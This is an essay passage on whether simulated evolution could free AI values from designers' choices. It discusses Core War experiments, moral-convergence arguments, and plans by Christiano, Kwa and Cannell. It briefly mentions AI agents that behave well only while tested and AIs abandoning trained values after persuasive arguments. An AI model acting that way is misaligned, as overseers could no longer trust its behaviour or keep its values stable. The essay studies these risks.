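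The most encouraging recent result for defenders comes from Core War, a 1984 programming game in which programs called warriors share a simulated computer's memory and try to make each other crash. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write and modify warriors. In each round, their system evolved a new warrior to defeat all the winners of earlier rounds. They ran the whole process 96 times, starting from a different human-written warrior each time.

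To compare the runs, Kumar and colleagues recorded how each winner performed against 317 human-written warriors it had not trained against. Over successive rounds, the records of winners from separate runs grew more similar, while their code remained as varied as before. They compare this to the eyes of insects and mammals, which evolved separately to do the same job.

The convergence was weak. It did not appear in every run and became clear only when the researchers pooled many runs. If the trend continued, complete convergence would take an exponential number of rounds. Some of the similarity may also be a by-product of success, because two warriors that beat nearly every opponent have nearly the same record even if they fight differently.

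The runs started with different warriors but shared everything else. In every run, GPT-4.1 mini proposed the changes, the same simulated machine executed them, and the same fitness rule applied. At each step, the rule divided a fixed number of points among the warriors still alive, so a warrior gained by surviving and by eliminating others. The experiment is evidence that a starting point can lose some of its influence within one design. It did not test whether a different fitness rule would produce the same behaviour. The behaviours that converged were ways to survive, and the rule had already made survival the goal.

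### Convergence on moral truth

Some people hope that agents with different designs would come to agree because there are moral facts that do not depend on anybody's attitudes. If so, sufficiently intelligent minds might discover those facts, much as separate civilisations would discover the same prime numbers. Agents that became wise enough would then end up with the same ethics, whatever their designers did.

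One proposed test is to simulate the brains of very different animals, such as a fruit fly and an octopus, raise their mental abilities to the human level or beyond, and see whether they share any moral intuitions. People would have to decide how to enhance these minds and might build in their own ethics by accident. To reduce that influence, they could let the enhancements evolve over millions of simulated generations.

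Critics object that anyone able to design minds could make them believe in any ethical system, so agreement would depend on which minds the experimenters included. If the minds evolve instead, the same problem arises in the design of their world. If every simulated world rewarded agents for keeping promises, the octopus and the fly might agree that promises are binding because both had evolved under that incentive.

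Bayes' rule gives the weight of such evidence. Let *M* be the claim that there are moral facts that minds can discover, and *C* the observation that the minds agree. Then

P(*M*|*C*) / P(not *M*|*C*) = [P(*M*) / P(not *M*)] × [P(*C*|*M*) / P(*C*|not *M*)]

Suppose somebody initially gives *M* a probability of 20%. If the minds come from similar worlds, they might agree with probability 0.9 if *M* is true and 0.8 if it is false. Observing agreement would then raise the probability of *M* only to about 22%. If the worlds were so different that agreement had a probability of 0.3 with moral facts and 0.1 without them, observing it would raise the probability of *M* to about 43%. Agreement is stronger evidence for *M* when it is harder to explain in another way, so researchers would need worlds that share as few incentives as possible. They could hardly remove every shared incentive, because anything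 that evolves has to reproduce.

Selection over millions of generations may also push minds away from any ethics we would recognise. In worlds with plenty of resources, agents that want as many descendants as possible will tend to replace the rest. They might not regard this desire as a moral principle. Humans evolved strong sexual desires, but few think morality consists in satisfying them as often as possible.

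A more basic problem is that selection does not reward agents for being right about morality. Dale and Saad discuss a family of arguments that use this fact to cast doubt on human values. They illustrate it with a case adapted from the philosopher Richard Joyce. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then learn that somebody gave you a pill designed to produce this belief. The belief might still be true by coincidence, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. *Evolutionary debunking arguments* treat natural selection as the pill:

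1. Natural selection significantly shaped our values.
2. Natural selection does not track moral truth.
3. Therefore, our values are unjustified.

Sharon Street supports the second premise by arguing that we have no reason to think knowing moral truths would have helped our ancestors reproduce, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if selection had led us to those truths.

Dale and Saad discuss human values and how AI systems might react to evolutionary debunking arguments, but the reasoning applies at least as well to agents that evolve in a simulation. Their designer can read the rules that determined which agents reproduced, and will find that they include energy, damage and offspring but not moral truth. If a thousand runs under the same rules ended with the same value, the agreement would be evidence about the effect of those rules, not about whether the value is morally correct.

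Defenders can reasonably reply that some debunking arguments target only particular values. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that evolution undermines our trust in selfish values but not in impartial concern for everyone, which selection would not obviously favour. Perhaps evolved minds would reason their way from selfish values to impartial concern. If so, reasoning would produce the agreement, and evolution would matter only because it had produced minds that could reason. The agents would also have to care about the conclusion, since an agent might understand that others' suffering is bad and still do nothing about it.

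Street herself thinks that moral facts depend on the attitudes of those who make moral judgements, so if evolution had gone differently, the moral facts would be different too. Agents from two simulated worlds could then disagree without either being mistaken, but her view gives no reason to predict that all worlds would arrive at the same values.

Debunking arguments remain very controversial. As Dale and Saad note, some philosophers reject them because they would undermine too many of our other beliefs. The arguments also give no advantage to values that people choose for a machine, because human values evolved too, and people often influence others without regard to truth. An AI that took such arguments seriously might question every value whose origin it could trace, whether to the rules of the world it evolved in or to a company's training. Dale and Saad therefore want AI systems to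 err on the side of changing their values too little. Even an evolved value that appeared in every run might not last, because the agents might abandon it after learning where it came from.

### When someone has to choose a run

Apart from self-preservation, there is little evidence that different designs would lead to the same values. If all runs produce the same values, it makes no difference which one a designer uses. But if they produce different values, somebody has to decide which agents to keep, release or copy, and a designer who decides by looking at the agents' values brings back the preferences that evolution was supposed to exclude.

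Choosing among runs can strongly affect the result. In *Identifying potentiating events in evolutionary search using replay experiments*, Ferguson and Lalejini (2026) evolved 1,000 populations of 500 small programs for 200 generations. The programs had to label a number "small" if it was below 1,000, "large" if it was above 2,000, and neither if it was in between. More than half of the populations got stuck solving 75% of the training cases, and only three produced a perfect solution.

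They then examined how those three had succeeded. They saved each population at every generation up to its solution and restarted each saved population 100 times with new random numbers, about 37,000 extra runs in all. In one history, the share of restarts that succeeded jumped from 1% to 40% between generations 38 and 39. The jump did not show in the best program's score. By generation 57 nearly every restart succeeded, although the original population did not find its solution until generation 75. In another history, the chance of success fell substantially along the way.

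A designer who started from the population of generation 39 would therefore get a solution in about 40% of runs instead of 0.3%. The same method would work for values. Someone who wanted gentle agents could find a generation after which gentleness became likely, and start all later runs there. They could do this without changing the rules of the world or knowing which mutation was responsible. The method needs at least one run that produced the desired result, and the extra runs take far more computing time than the original one.

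### Three plans that include a choice

Everyone who has considered using evolved minds in practice adds a choice of this kind. In 2018, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano asked which AI systems we could accept as successors even if they did not try to do what we want. He described a deliberately implausible strategy in which we would simulate the Earth, wait or restart until evolution produced a civilisation slightly less mature than ours, then show its members the real world and let them take over. If every civilisation did this instead of accepting a 10% risk of extinction, each would in effect swap places with another.

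However, ruthless civilisations would accept control of other worlds and never give up their own. Christiano proposed testing the simulated civilisation first and handing over control only if it was "nice", meaning that it would make the same offer to others. The civilisation would also have to be selective, because one that gave control to anyone would pass it on to the ruthless ones. If only one civilisation in ten qualified, the search would require about ten times as many simulations.

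The test matters more than the simulation for what kind of successor we would get. Suppose one civilisation in ten is nice, and the test passes 95% of the nice ones and 5% of the others. Out of every 1,000 civilisations, 95 nice ones and 45 others would pass, so almost a third of those that pass would be the wrong kind. With a perfect test, every successor would be nice, even though nine in ten civilisations were not.

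Christiano's test covers only a small part of what a civilisation cares about. It examines how the civilisation would treat others in a similar position, but not its art, religion or family life. Picking out one civilisation in ten supplies log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits of information, roughly the answers to three yes-or-no questions. Everything else would come from the simulated history. Christiano also had a weak intuition that details such as slightly larger planets would make little moral difference. He still preferred to build AI that does what people want, since people could then take more time before making an irreversible decision.

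The researcher Thomas Kwa proposed a more practical version, though he gave it less than a 20% chance of being a good idea. He suggested that if we cannot specify human values, we might reproduce the process that led to them. Researchers would identify the features of human evolution that mattered for our values and build them into a training process, leaving out the rest to save computing power. These might include brains whose structure depends on genes, the ability to learn what others think by asking them, and pair-bonding, which makes romantic love possible. He thought fewer than 100 such features might preserve half the value of a future guided by human values.

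Kwa's argument depends on distinguishing a list of human values from the process that produced it. The list may be fragile, so that leaving out one item, such as the love of novelty, would ruin the result, but the process might be much sturdier, and a slightly different history might have led to values nearly as good. This claim covers only designs close to human evolution, and critics doubt that the range is wide enough to be useful. A rerun of evolution that began with chimpanzees might produce familiar values, but one that began with the first self-copying molecules probably would not, and even people with nearly the same biology and culture disagree about important moral questions.

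Researchers would choose each feature on Kwa's list because they expected it to lead to values they approve of, so the list would express their preferences. He also suggested breeding the last few generations for willingness to cooperate with aliens, wide moral concern and caution about building AI. Repeated selection gives a designer much more control than a single choice at the end. Breeders who keep the preferred half of each generation can add up to one bit of selection per generation, and Kwa estimated that turning wolves into dogs took thousands of bits. He thought deception would probably not be a serious problem if the breeding was brief and ended before the agents became smarter than people. He worried more about computing power, because developers might agree on a plan that needs three times as much as ordinary AI but would be unlikely to agree on one that needs a thousand times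 as much.

Jake Cannell's 2022 plan centred on the designers' choice of mechanisms. He wanted to build AI with mechanisms modelled on those behind human empathy and love, and to test it in "simboxes", closed simulated worlds whose inhabitants know nothing about the world outside. Developers would observe how altruistic the agents were, improve the design and try again. The inhabitants' ignorance matters because an agent that knew about the test might behave well only until it had passed.

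Kwa and Cannell both hoped to get good values without anyone having to write them down, and both relied on people to recognise those values when they appeared. Neither wanted agents whose values were independent of ours. Their plans are evidence of what simulated evolution might be useful for, but they don't support the idea that it would free an agent from its designers' choices, because they rely on those choices at the decisive points.

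### Drawing lots and keeping every lineage

A designer who wanted to avoid this could choose a run by lottery. That would remove any preference among the finished runs, but the odds would still depend on which designs were in the draw and how the lottery worked. Suppose a designer has 90 runs of one world, all peaceful, and 10 runs of another, all violent. Drawing from all 100 runs gives a 10% chance of violent agents, while drawing a world first and then one of its runs gives a 50% chance. Both methods are random, and nothing in the simulations determines which is fair.

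Few designers would accept every result of the lottery. If it produced a society of torturers, most would refuse to release that society and would draw again. If seven runs in ten are violent, a designer who vetoes violence always ends up with one of the other three, so the lottery only determines which of the runs acceptable to the designer is released.

Designers can rarely keep every lineage in practice, though doing so would seem to avoid the choice. The program that Kumar and colleagues used to preserve variety sorted warriors into cells by how many processes they started and how much memory they used, then kept only the best warrior in each cell. The researchers chose those two features because they capture important parts of Core War strategy. An archive of societies sorted by size and technology would similarly discard the gentler of two societies in the same cell if the harsher one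 scored higher.

Even with unlimited storage, the designer would have to decide how much computing power each lineage gets. Equal shares per lineage would favour small lineages, while equal shares per agent would favour those that multiply fastest. If the designer released all the lineages into one world to compete, they would be evolving again under rules that somebody had written, and small differences in growth would decide which lineages lasted.

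The lineages could also share power by voting. Dale and Saad propose a parliament of AI systems with very different outlooks, which can act only when all or a large majority of its members agree. They intend it to protect against AIs that change their values in response to a persuasive argument, but a designer could also use agents from different runs as its members. If each of three members had a 20% chance of approving a harmful action, and they judged independently, all three would approve it only 0.8% of the time. If they shared a bias, the figure could be as high as 20%. The parliament's safety would therefore depend on how different its members were. Somebody would also have to choose the members, set the majority they needed and decide what they could vote on.
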